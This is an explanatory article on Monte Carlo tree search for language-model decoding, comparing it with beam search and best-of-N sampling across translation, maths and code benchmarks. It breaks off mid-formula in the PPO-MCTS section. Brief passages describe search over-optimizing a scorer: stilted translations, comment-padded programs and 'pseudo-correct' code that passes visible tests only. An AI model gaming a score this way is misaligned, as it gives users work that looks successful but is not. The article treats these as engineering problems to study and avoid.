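# Monte Carlo tree search over a language model's tokens: lost answers, validity checks and the comparison with best-of-N sampling

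## What does it mean to search over a language model's possible outputs?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly running this computation, picking a next fragment and appending it to the text. The model can write a correction later, but it cannot delete what it has already written, and one bad fragment near the start can spoil everything after it. One remedy is Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, which use it to try out lines of play and spend more effort on those that have gone well so far. Applied to a language model, it tries out continuations of a text in the same way. The main alternative, which is much simpler, is to have the model write many complete answers and keep the best one.

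### The tree of prefixes

A language model writes text in fragments called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol (Sharon, 2026, *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*). Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities depend on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

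The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix before it. For a prompt x and tokens y₁ to y_T:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09, the product of the three. An output is finished when it reaches a length limit or when the model generates the token that marks the end of the text.

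The possible outputs form a tree with the prompt at its root. Each node represents a prefix and has one branch for every token in the vocabulary, until the output is finished at a leaf. Ordinary generation follows a single path from the root to a leaf.

The tree is enormous. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has a vocabulary of 262,144 (2¹⁸) tokens, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). Two tokens allow about 69 billion sequences, ten allow about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, and a hundred (a short paragraph) allow more than 10⁵⁴¹. These counts are slightly too high because some outputs end early. Even with DeepSeek-V3's smaller vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, a hundred tokens allow about 10⁵¹¹ sequences. A program can visit only a tiny fraction of such a tree, and the methods below differ in which part they visit.

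### Standard ways of choosing an output

A decoding method is a rule for picking tokens, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the common ones. Greedy decoding follows a single path, taking the most probable token at every step. That path may not be the most probable one overall, because every continuation of a very probable first token can be improbable.

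Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and at high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

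Adjusting the temperature leaves every branch of the tree with some probability, however small, but two popular cut-offs remove branches entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens after a given prefix and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, so the number of remaining branches varies from node to node.

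Beam search follows K paths through the tree at once. At each step, it extends every prefix it has kept by every possible token, ranks the results by the probability of the whole prefix, and keeps the top K. When K is 1, this is greedy decoding. Beam search is already a search over the tree, but it selects for probable text and never checks whether that text solves the task.

Best-of-N sampling brings the task in at the end. The program draws N complete outputs independently, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest score. The score may come from running a program against its tests or from a second model trained to judge answers. (Some authors use the name differently: Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, mean by it the most probable of N samples, with no outside score.)

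### Why the most probable text can be wrong

Suppose a shop cuts a price of $100 by 20 percent and then raises the reduced price by 20 percent, and the prompt asks for the final price. The answer is $96, though $100 is tempting. Imagine a model that, with probability 0.4, writes "$100" (treated here as one token) and stops. With probability 0.6, it begins with "After" and works through the two steps. Assume the working can take ten equally probable forms, of which nine reach $96 and one contains a mistake. Each worked answer then has probability 0.06, so the most probable single text is the wrong answer "$100", at 0.40.

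Yet a random sample from this model is right 54 percent of the time, because there are many correct answers, even though each one is improbable. Greedy decoding also gives a correct answer, since it takes "After" at the first step and then produces one of the ten workings. Beam search with two beams does worse than either. It keeps "$100" as a candidate while the probability of each working falls with every token, and then returns "$100".

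Real models show versions of this. In machine translation, where beam search was long the standard, Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that the most probable output was often the empty string. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found that random sampling rarely produces it. Among 1,000 random translations per input, the empty string appeared about once for the inputs where it appeared at all. Welleck and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, even though that sequence is extremely unlikely.

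The gap between probable and correct answers remains in models newer than those translation systems. Zenn and Geiping tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine, code and instruction following. Across different questions, a model's more probable answers were usually more often correct, which makes sense if a model gives high probability to its answers on easy questions. Among 32 answers to the same question, the relation mostly vanished. The correlations between probability and correctness were scattered evenly around zero, and only the mathematics benchmark MATH500 had a positive average. The second comparison matters for search because a search always chooses among answers to one question.

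This is unsurprising given how language models are trained. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the standard training objective rewards matching the statistics of a body of text and contains no term for whether a statement is true. A search for correct answers therefore needs some other signal to guide it.

### Having a correct answer and picking it out

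Suppose one sample solves a given problem with probability p. All N independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This quantity is called coverage, or pass@N. If p = 0.05, coverage is 40 percent with ten samples, 92 percent with fifty and 99.4 percent with a hundred. If p = 0.001, it is less than 10 percent with a hundred samples and 63 percent with a thousand. If p = 0, coverage is zero for any number of samples.

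The formula holds for one problem at a time. Applying it to a model's average success rate across a benchmark overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96 percent of them. The success rates measured for each problem give a coverage of only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a model that solves one problem 54 percent of the time and another never also averages 27 percent, but its coverage can never exceed one half. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula applied to an average gives only an upper bound on coverage whenever success rates vary.

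Researchers therefore compute coverage for each problem and then take the mean. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the standard estimate. This involves drawing a large number of samples for each problem, here 256, counting the correct ones, and calculating the share of all possible groups of N of those samples that contain at least one correct sample.

Coverage is the success rate a system could achieve with a perfect judge. A system that must return one answer also has to recognize a correct one, which is a separate difficulty. Suppose again that p = 0.05, and that a checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples, 50 are correct, and the checker accepts 45 of them. It also accepts about 48 of the 950 wrong answers. If the system returns a random accepted answer, it is right slightly less than half the time. More samples do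 not change the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the success rate levels off at that share. Iyengar derives the exact formula for this selection rule.

Majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the samples, also has a limit. In Iyengar's data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, its accuracy stays near 43 percent while coverage climbs to 98 percent. On a hard set of formal geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but raised the accuracy of the answer returned by a trained selection method only from 37.87 to 37.99 percent. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the success rate after selection. Anyone who claims that a method "solves" some share of problems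 with N samples should say whether they mean coverage or the success rate after selection.

### Valid is not the same as correct

For some tasks, a program can check part of what makes an answer good without knowing the answer. Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into a target configuration, and the output is a list of actions. The hand cannot pick up a block while it is holding another. In *SEM-CTRL*, Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026) use the puzzle to distinguish valid outputs, which obey the formal rules of the task, from correct outputs, which solve it. If the goal is to put block A on block B, the plan "pick up A, put down A" is valid because the hand can carry out both actions, but it is not correct because A does not end up on B. The plan "pick up A, stack A on B" is both valid and correct.

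Validity checks can be more or less strict. "Pick up A, pick up B" would pass a check of grammar alone, but it breaks the rule about the full hand. Albinhassan and colleagues measured the different levels on three string-writing tasks, one of which asks for some number of a's followed by the same number of b's and then of c's. If the prompt calls for three of each, "aaabbc" has the letters in the right order but the wrong counts, "aabbcc" is valid but too short, and only "aaabbbccc" is correct. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, got the basic grammar right in 99 percent of cases, satisfied the full rules in 39 percent and gave the correct string in 30 percent.

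The distinction matters for search because the two properties can be checked at different times. A rule-checker can often reject a prefix as soon as it breaks a rule, but we usually don't know whether a valid prefix will lead to a solution until the output is complete.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The tree, the token probabilities and the score fit together in a Markov decision process, a standard framework in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the version for text. A state is a prefix, and an action is a next token. Appending the token to the prefix gives the new state, so transitions are deterministic. The reward is zero at every step until the end token, when it is the task's score for the finished output. The language model is the policy,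 the rule that gives each action its probability in each state.

The designer of the search chooses how much text counts as one action. Many systems use a whole sentence or reasoning step rather than a single token, which makes the tree much shallower. But each node then has as many possible branches as there are sentences, which is too many for any program to list, so the program has to sample a few.

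Text is convenient to search because its transitions are deterministic. No opponent or random event changes the position, so a program can store any prefix and return later to exactly the same point. The late reward makes search harder, because a half-written answer has no score. It does have a value, which Han and Hu define as the expected reward if the model continues from that prefix in its usual way. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of the prompt is p, the success rate of a single sample.

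In the shop example, the value at the root is 0.54. If the answer begins with "$100", the value drops to 0, because the model stops there with a wrong answer. If it begins with "After", the value rises to 0.9. The root's value is the average of these two, weighted by the probabilities of the branches, or 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Best-of-N sampling starts every answer from the root, so on average four in ten begin with "$100" and are wrong. A program that had the values in advance would start all its samples from "After". In practice, it has to use some of its computation to estimate them, either by completing a few answers from each branch or by using a model trained to predict the outcome. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the values and chooses between branches at the same time.

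## How does Monte Carlo tree search choose the next token?

Monte Carlo tree search begins with a tree that contains only the prompt and grows it one simulation at a time. In each simulation, the program follows a path down the tree, estimates how good the prefix at the end of the path is, and records the estimate at every node on that path. It uses these records to choose the path for the next simulation. When the budget (the computation allowed for the problem) runs out, the records show which next token has led to the best results.

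### Origins in computer Go

The method comes from programs that play the board game Go. Nobody had a good formula for judging an unfinished Go position, so some programs finished the game many times with random moves and averaged the scores. To save time, they then discarded the moves that looked worst. Rémi Coulom warned in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that this could remove a good move, because a move that looks bad at first may have a strong follow-up. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, kept every move available and tried the better-looking ones more often. It won a tournament of Go programs on a small 9×9 board.

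In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated the choice at each node as a bandit problem. A gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and those with few tries. Their rule, UCT, adds a bonus to each move's average result, with a larger bonus for moves that have had few tries. They proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of simulations grows.

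AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional player in October 2015, added neural networks to the search. One network gave each move a probability, called its prior, and the search tried moves with high priors first. Another predicted who would win from a given position. AlphaZero, a later version that also played chess, dropped the played-out games and relied on its network's predictions alone. A language model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so it can supply the priors for a search over text without extra training.

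### The four steps of a simulation

In the first step, selection, the program starts at the prompt and, at each node, follows the token with the highest score under a rule called PUCT until it reaches a prefix it has not yet expanded. In the expansion step, it runs the language model on that prefix and adds child nodes for possible next tokens. Most programs add only the few most probable tokens, which can exclude every correct answer from the tree.

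Next, in the evaluation step, the program estimates how good the new prefix is. The simplest method is a rollout, in which the language model completes the text and the program scores the result. A value network, trained to predict the final score from a prefix, can replace the rollout. In the last step, backpropagation, the program passes the score back up the path and updates the average at each node.

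In pseudocode, with N for the number of visits and Q for the average score:

```
root = node(prompt)
repeat until the budget is spent:
    node = root
    path = empty list

    # 1. Selection
    while node is expanded and its text is unfinished:
        a = token with the highest PUCT score at node
        append (node, a) to path
        node = child of node along a

    # 2. Expansion
    if the text of node is unfinished:
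        run the language model on node to get the priors
        add one child per token, with N = 0 and Q = 0

    # 3. Evaluation
    y = the text of node, completed by the model if unfinished
    r = score(y)

    # 4. Backpropagation
    for each (s, a) in path:
        N(s, a) = N(s, a) + 1
        Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + (r - Q(s, a)) / N(s, a)
```

In Go, a rollout can use random legal moves because the game still ends with a winner. Random tokens produce gibberish, so in text the language model has to write the rollout. *Enabling arbitrary translation objectives with Adaptive Tree Search* (2022) points out that a Go program can play hundreds of thousands of rollouts in less than a second, whereas each token of a text rollout may need a run of a neural network. The paper's method therefore makes a single greedy rollout from each node, which leaves no randomness in the search.

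Some programs replace the average in the last step with the maximum, so Q records the best score found below a token. Suppose four rollouts through one token score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and four through another all score 0.5. The average favours the second token, but the maximum favours the first. Using the maximum makes sense when the program needs only one good answer and the scores are reliable. If the scores are noisy, it favours tokens that scored well by chance. Coulom measured the error of both methods in Go by comparing each estimate with a later one based on twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the typical error was 6.4 points with the average and 41.7 with the maximum. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.5 points against 1.9.

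### The PUCT rule

Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, used PUCT for text in the same form as the later Go programs. At a prefix s, each possible next token a gets the score

PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have taken token a at this prefix, or 0 if there have been none.
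- P(a | s) is the prior, the probability that the language model gives to token a after s.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken token a at s.
- Σ_b N(s, b) is the same count added up over all the tokens at s.
- c is a constant, chosen by the designer, that sets how much the second term matters.

The first term favours tokens that have led to good results. The second is a bonus for exploration. Each visit to a token increases the denominator and shrinks that token's bonus, while visits to other tokens increase the numerator and make its bonus grow. The bonus can grow without limit, so the search eventually visits every token in the tree that has a prior above zero, though this can take many simulations. With c = 1, an untried token with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.001 × √N after N simulations, which takes 40,000 simulations to reach 0.2.

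The two terms also need to be on a similar scale. If the task's scores run from 0 to 100, a bonus of 0.2 makes almost no difference. Leblond and colleagues rescaled Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far in the tree. They also applied a temperature to the priors and found that they had to tune it together with c to get good results.

### A worked example

Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, can follow the prompt, with priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Only C leads to a correct answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every rollout scores 0.2 through A, 0 through B and 1 through C. The program has already expanded the root, c is 1, and ties go to the token with the larger prior.

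| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.050 | A |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.354 | 0.071 | A |
| 4 | 0.503 | 0.433 | 0.087 | A |
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.100 | B |
| 6 | 0.513 | 0.280 | 0.112 | A |
| 12 | 0.411 | 0.415 | 0.166 | B |
| 21 | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.224 | B |
| 31 | 0.337 | 0.342 | 0.274 | B |
| 42 | 0.318 | 0.320 | 0.320 | B |
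| 43 | 0.319 | 0.270 | 0.324 | C |
| 44 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 1.164 | C |

The program chooses A in every simulation between 6 and 42 that the table omits. A has one visit before simulation 2, so its score is 0.2 + 0.70 × √1 / 2 = 0.55. The program first chooses B at simulation 5. B's rollout scores 0 and its bonus halves, so the program goes back to A.

The search first tries C at simulation 43. At simulation 42, C ties exactly with B, because B's prior is five times larger but its four visits divide its bonus by five. The program breaks the tie in B's favor, which delays C by one simulation. Once C has scored 1, the search selects C every time until simulation 580, when it tries B again.

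Plain sampling would usually have found C sooner. A random draw from the same priors picks C once in twenty tries on average, so the chance of drawing it at least once in 43 tries is 89 percent. PUCT is slower here because A's modest but reliable 0.2 keeps attracting simulations. Its advantage comes after it finds C, when it sends every simulation there, while sampling still picks C only 5 percent of the time. This doesn't help here, because the first rollout through C is already a full solution, but it would if C were only a promising start that needed much more search. A larger c makes the search try unlikely tokens earlier. With c doubled to 2, it first visits C at simulation 29.

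### Committing to a token or returning the best completion

To turn the finished tree into an answer, the program can commit to one token, make the resulting prefix its new root and search again from there, as in Go, where a program plays a move and then searches for the next one. It usually picks the token with the most visits, but it can also pick the one with the highest Q.

The two criteria can lead to different choices. After 50 simulations in the example, A has 37 visits, B has 5 and C has 8. A program that chooses by visits would commit to A and permanently lose the correct answer, while one that chooses by Q would pick C. C only overtakes A in visits at simulation 80. Counting visits is safer when the scores are unreliable, since a high average from a few visits may be a fluke. In experiments by Leblond and colleagues, choosing by Q worked better where their value network was accurate,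 and counting visits worked better where it was not. Similarly, using the maximum in backpropagation worked better where the network was accurate, and using the average worked better where it was not.

The alternative is to start every simulation from the original prompt and, at the end, return the highest-scoring completion that any rollout produced. An early mistake then uses up some simulations, but later ones can still avoid it. This approach needs a way to score finished answers during the search, such as tests for a computer program. Committing to one token at a time can work with just a value network, but it requires a new round of simulations for every token. At 50 simulations per token, a 200-token answer takes 10,000 simulations, although the search can reuse the part of the tree below each chosen token.

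*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compared committing with restarting from the prompt until the search reaches a finished answer, and neither was better on every task. Both versions used a value network, and in the tasks described here each action was a sentence or a whole move. With Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, restarting solved more problems in the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers (71.3 percent against 63.3). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, committing was more accurate (51.9 percent against 47.8), even though restarting used six times as many tokens. In chess endgames played by the even smaller GPT-2 small, restarting won 98.8 percent of games and committing won 96.9 percent.

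### Tokens or sentences as actions

Feng and colleagues also show how much the size of an action affects the size of the tree. When the task was to write replies that people would prefer, they searched over tokens, with up to 50 per node and a depth of 64, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ paths. For GSM8K, they searched over sentences, with up to 6 per node and a depth of 8, which gives about 1.7 million paths.

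The smaller tree leaves out most possible text. At each node, the program samples a few next sentences and drops the duplicates, and simulations can then continue from that node only with the sentences that remain. On some tasks, the number of samples greatly affects both accuracy and the amount of text generated. In the Game of 24, raising the limit from 6 to 50 per node increased the accuracy of the committing search from 41.6 to 74.5 percent and more than doubled the number of tokens it generated.

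A search over single tokens has trouble reaching deep into an answer. Each simulation expands at most one node, so 256 simulations can extend the tree at most 256 tokens beyond the prompt, and much less if they spread over several branches. If the decisive choice comes after 300 tokens, the search can reach it only by committing to earlier tokens along the way. It also uses simulations on tokens that offer no real choice, such as the second half of a long word. However, it can change one character of a program or one digit of a calculation while keeping everything before it.

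### Early uses in translation and controlled generation

Researchers first tried token-level search on translation. *Neural Machine Translation with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Parker and Chen, 2020) applied an AlphaZero-style search to German–English translation. The search outperformed actor-critic methods, which are reinforcement learning methods that train a value network alongside the translation model.

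A year later, Leblond and colleagues at DeepMind ran a broader comparison on translation from English into German and French, allowing 50 runs of the model per output token. One of their measures was BLEU, which counts a translation's overlap with a human reference. Beam search scored slightly higher than tree search, with 27.75 against 27.47 for German and 39.24 against 39.12 for French, and used a fraction of the computation. Predicting this score was almost impossible for the value network, because it had no access to the reference, and predicting what the reference would say is the translation problem itself.

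Tree search did better on a second measure, which a program can compute from the source sentence and the translation alone. For French it scored 86.31, against 84.48 for beam search and 86.12 for best-of-N sampling. With 300 runs per token, best-of-N scored higher, at 86.90 against 86.66 for tree search. The comparison favoured best-of-N in one respect, because best-of-N ranked its samples by the measure itself, while tree search had only a value network's predictions of it. The measure was also a poor guide to translation quality. The trained model's output scored higher than the human references, and Leblond and colleagues noticed that searching hard for a high score led to stilted, word-for-word translations.

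Other researchers scored the text with a second model, called a discriminator. In *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), the discriminator learns to tell human writing from machine writing. An ordinary left-to-right method cannot go back if it reaches a prefix from which every continuation looks machine-written. The paper applies PUCT to the whole vocabulary, with the discriminator in place of a value network, so that the program can look ahead before choosing a token. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses this search during training to steer the text the model learns from towards high discriminator scores.

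The same idea works for controlled generation, in which the text must have a certain property, such as a positive tone. A classifier that detects the property supplies the score, and the language model's priors keep the text fluent, so the language model doesn't need retraining. Many language models already come with a suitable scorer, because developers often train them with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also produces a value network. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses that network to guide a token-level search.

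### Searching for computer programs that pass tests

Code suits this method well because a computer can run a finished program and count the tests it passes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, built a token-level search for programming competition problems. The search scored each program by the share of public tests it passed. Private tests, which the search did not use, measured whether the final program was correct.

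Their search follows the pseudocode above with a few changes. Expansion adds only the three most probable tokens. The rollout is a greedy completion, Q is the maximum score found below a token, and the search returns the best program from any rollout. They also changed the bonus in the selection rule, replacing the square root of the visits with the square root of their logarithm, multiplied by a weight that grows slowly with the visits. As visits to a node increase from 100 to 10,000, the bonus of an untried token grows about 2.4-fold under this rule and tenfold under PUCT.

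They tested the search on problems from APPS and CodeContests, using two small models trained on competition problems, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. They compared it with best-of-N sampling, which picked the sample that passed the most public tests. Both methods were limited to the same number of complete programs written by the model, and to the three most probable tokens at each step. The table shows the percentage of problems for which GPT-2's final program passed all the private tests.

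| Problem set | Best-of-N, 256 programs | Tree search, 256 programs | Best-of-N, 512 programs | Tree search, 512 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory | 13.80 | 13.10 | 14.80 | 14.40 |
| APPS interview | 5.70 | 6.10 | 6.97 | 6.63 |
| APPS competition | 2.30 | 3.10 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| CodeContests | 3.64 | 4.85 | 4.24 | 4.85 |

The two models, two budgets and four problem sets give 16 such comparisons. Tree search solved more problems in ten of them, fewer in four and the same number in two. Some of the differences are tiny. CodeContests has 165 test problems, so 4.24 and 4.85 percent correspond to seven and eight solved problems. Tree search had a higher average share of private tests passed in all 16 comparisons, usually by about one percentage point or less. The search was built to increase this share, but a program that passes 80 percent of its tests is still wrong.

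Tree search had the clearest advantage over sampling when each method wrote few programs. On the introductory problems, when each method wrote ten programs and submitted the best one, tree search solved 8.1 percent and sampling solved 6.5 percent. With a hundred programs, tree search solved 11.6 percent and sampling 11.4 percent, but sampling had slightly higher coverage (28.3 percent against 27.3).

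The gains over beam search appear much larger, but they combine the benefit of the tree with the benefit of having tests, because beam search wrote one program and never ran a test. With OpenAI's Codex, a stronger model of the time, tree search fully solved 31 percent of a set of 100 introductory problems, compared with 14 percent for beam search. Even a few tests help a lot. On the first 500 introductory problems, GPT-2 with tree search solved 7.4 percent with one public test, 13.4 percent with three and 14.8 percent with an average of about ten.

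Zhang and colleagues also tried random rollouts in place of greedy ones on the same 500 problems. They concluded that greedy rollouts were better overall because their programs passed more tests on average. At larger budgets, however, random rollouts fully solved more problems. With 512 programs, they solved 17.2 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for greedy rollouts. One plausible reason is that greedy rollouts from neighbouring prefixes tend to produce similar programs, while random ones add variety.

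The designer writes the scoring function, so the same search can optimize for other goals. Rewarding shorter programs cut their average length from 248 to 191 characters and barely affected the share of tests passed. A fixed reward for each comment line would lead the search to fill programs with meaningless, repeated comments, so Zhang and colleagues capped the reward for comments and added a penalty for length.

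### Reusing earlier computation

A naive version of this search repeats a lot of work. Suppose the greedy rollout from the prefix "x =" is "x = int(input())". When the search later reaches the prefix "x = int", the greedy rollout from there produces the same program. Zhang and colleagues therefore stored every finished program with its score and reused it whenever a new prefix matched its beginning. They also cached the next-token probabilities that the model computed during rollouts, because the expansion step uses them too. On 100 problems, the two caches cut the running time from 2,206 to 1,312 seconds. The cache of finished programs alone cut it to 1,431 seconds.

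*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Code Generation using LLMs* (Shin and Patro, 2024) describes a short reimplementation of the method, run on a laptop with a compressed version of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a small model from 2023. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, the search averaged 15.5 simulations per task but wrote only 3.6 different programs, so most rollouts repeated an earlier program. The search, which stopped as soon as a program passed all the tests, solved 92.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.7 percent coverage for 20 independent samples.

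The result was the reverse on tasks in Verilog, a chip-design language that the model knew less well. The search solved 46.8 percent and 20 samples covered 51.3 percent. Shin and Patro blamed the model's poor priors for sending the search down the wrong branches. The search also had fewer tokens to choose from at each step, the five most probable compared with the sampler's fifty. In both experiments, the search used the benchmark's own tests as its score, so the results measure whether it found a correct program, not whether it could recognize one without those tests.

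A third kind of cache stores the model's internal calculations for a prefix, so that the model doesn't have to reread the whole text to add a token. All the branches below a node can share these calculations. Feng and colleagues note that a large tree has too many nodes to fit in a graphics processor's memory, and that moving the data to and from ordinary memory is slow. Their program did not yet have this cache, and its timings show that token counts alone can understate how long tree search takes. On GSM8K, the committing search took 0.41 seconds per problem to generate 561 tokens, while ten independent samples took 0.37 seconds for about 1,000 tokens. The search spent the extra time on calls to the value network and on managing the tree.

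## How can an unfinished text be scored?

After each expansion, the search needs to score a prefix, but the task's own scoring rule usually can't do this because, for example, half a program doesn't run. A reward that is zero until the last token is called sparse. A dense reward gives a score at every step, so the search can compare two prefixes without finishing either. When the reward is sparse, the search can finish the text and score the result, or it can use a model that judges the prefix directly.

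### Finishing the text and checking the result

A program can check a rollout by running code against tests. It can also carry out a Blocksworld plan in a simulator and measure the distance to the goal, as Albinhassan and colleagues do. The average score of many random rollouts approaches the value of the prefix, its expected reward. No scorer needs training, but a small number of rollouts gives a noisy estimate. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the average over n rollouts is

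√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a prefix's rollouts succeed with probability p = 0.5, a score based on four rollouts has a standard error of 0.25. If the search also runs four rollouts from a better prefix, whose rollouts succeed 70 percent of the time, the better prefix scores higher only about 60 percent of the time. The worse one scores higher 17 percent of the time, and the rest are ties. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts.

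Rare successes are even harder to detect. If each rollout has a probability p = 0.05 of succeeding, all four fail 81 percent of the time, and the prefix then looks like a dead end. Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, helps because a failed rollout can still provide some information.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Four rollouts from the 50th token of a 200-token answer generate 600 tokens to score one node. A single greedy rollout generates 150 tokens and has no sampling noise, but it produces only one continuation, which may contain a mistake even if the prefix was good.

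The checker can be wrong too. In *AdverMCTS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a program pseudo-correct if it passes the public tests, which the search can run, but fails the hidden ones. They allowed at most five public tests per problem. A second tree search then wrote extra test inputs on which the candidate programs disagreed, and the language model decided which output was right. In one sample of programs that passed the public tests, 291 were pseudo-correct and the published error rates imply that about 273 were correct, so slightly more than half of the sample was wrong. The extra tests rejected 165 of the 291 pseudo-correct programs, but also 16 percent of the correct ones.

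On balance, the extra tests helped. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small 2025 model, an ordinary tree search over reasoning steps solved 43 percent of a set of APPS problems, and the search with extra tests solved 50 percent. *RethinkMCTS* (2024) addresses the same weakness with less computation. Once a program passes every public test, the language model rates how likely it is to pass other tests, and this rating becomes part of the reward.

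### Training a network to predict the result

A value network replaces the rollouts with a prediction. To train one, Feng and colleagues had the language model write many answers to the training questions and gave each answer its true reward. Their value network has the same architecture as the language model, plus a small output layer that computes one number at every position. Training reduces the squared error

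L = average over answers of Σ_t (v(s_t) − z_t)²

where v(s_t) is the network's prediction for the prefix s_t and z_t is the target. The simplest target, called Monte Carlo, is the final reward of the answer that the prefix came from. If seven of ten answers that share a prefix are correct, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.7, which is also the average a program would get from those ten rollouts. An alternative target, TD-λ, mixes the final reward with the network's own predictions at later steps. This reduces the noise from any single answer, but errors in the later predictions leak into the earlier ones.

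Most of the computation happens in advance, when the network is trained. During the search, scoring a prefix takes one run of the network. But most long prefixes appear only once in the training data, so the network has to generalize from similar ones, and it can be badly wrong about unfamiliar text. In these experiments, using only a third of the training answers lowered the committing search's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.7 to 49.7 percent.

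Feng and colleagues tested the approach on five tasks. They used Llama 2 7B for the school mathematics, the Game of 24 and PrOntoQA, a set of logical deduction problems. They used GPT-2 small for the chess endgames and for writing the replies, which a reward model scored. The sampling column in the table shows results from choosing among independent samples with a second network trained to score finished answers. This took about as much computation as the committing search, or more. The "best next step" column shows results from taking the option with the highest value predicted by the value network at each step, without a full tree search.

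| Task | Greedy decoding | Sampling with a learned scorer | Best next step by value | Tree search, committing | Tree search, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 41.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Game of 24 (% correct) | 12.7 | 50.6 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| PrOntoQA (% correct) | 48.8 | 83.2 | 94.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chess endgames (% won) | 58.1 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 96.9 | 98.8 |
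| Replies (average reward) | 0.32 | 1.52 | −1.30 | 2.22 | 1.93 |

For the replies, taking the token with the highest predicted value at every step was worse than ignoring the value network, yet tree search with the same network got the highest reward. A single prediction is unreliable and a bad token can't be undone, so it helps that tree search combines the predictions for many later prefixes before it chooses a token. On GSM8K, where the tree was at most eight sentences deep, the full search did no better than either simpler method.

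Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the correct GSM8K answers the search had found. Its greedy accuracy rose from 41.4 to 47.9 percent, but fine-tuning on correct answers from ordinary sampling did almost as well, at 47.5 percent.

### Reusing the value network from preference training

The reinforcement learning method PPO needs its value network only during training, so developers usually discard it afterwards. *Don't throw away your value model!* introduces PPO-MCTS, a search that uses this network in place of rollouts and makes two changes to standard MCTS.

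The first change concerns the reward. PPO subtracts a penalty at each token for drifting away from the original model, which discourages strange text that happens to earn a high reward. PPO-MCTS puts the same penalty into its averages:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)

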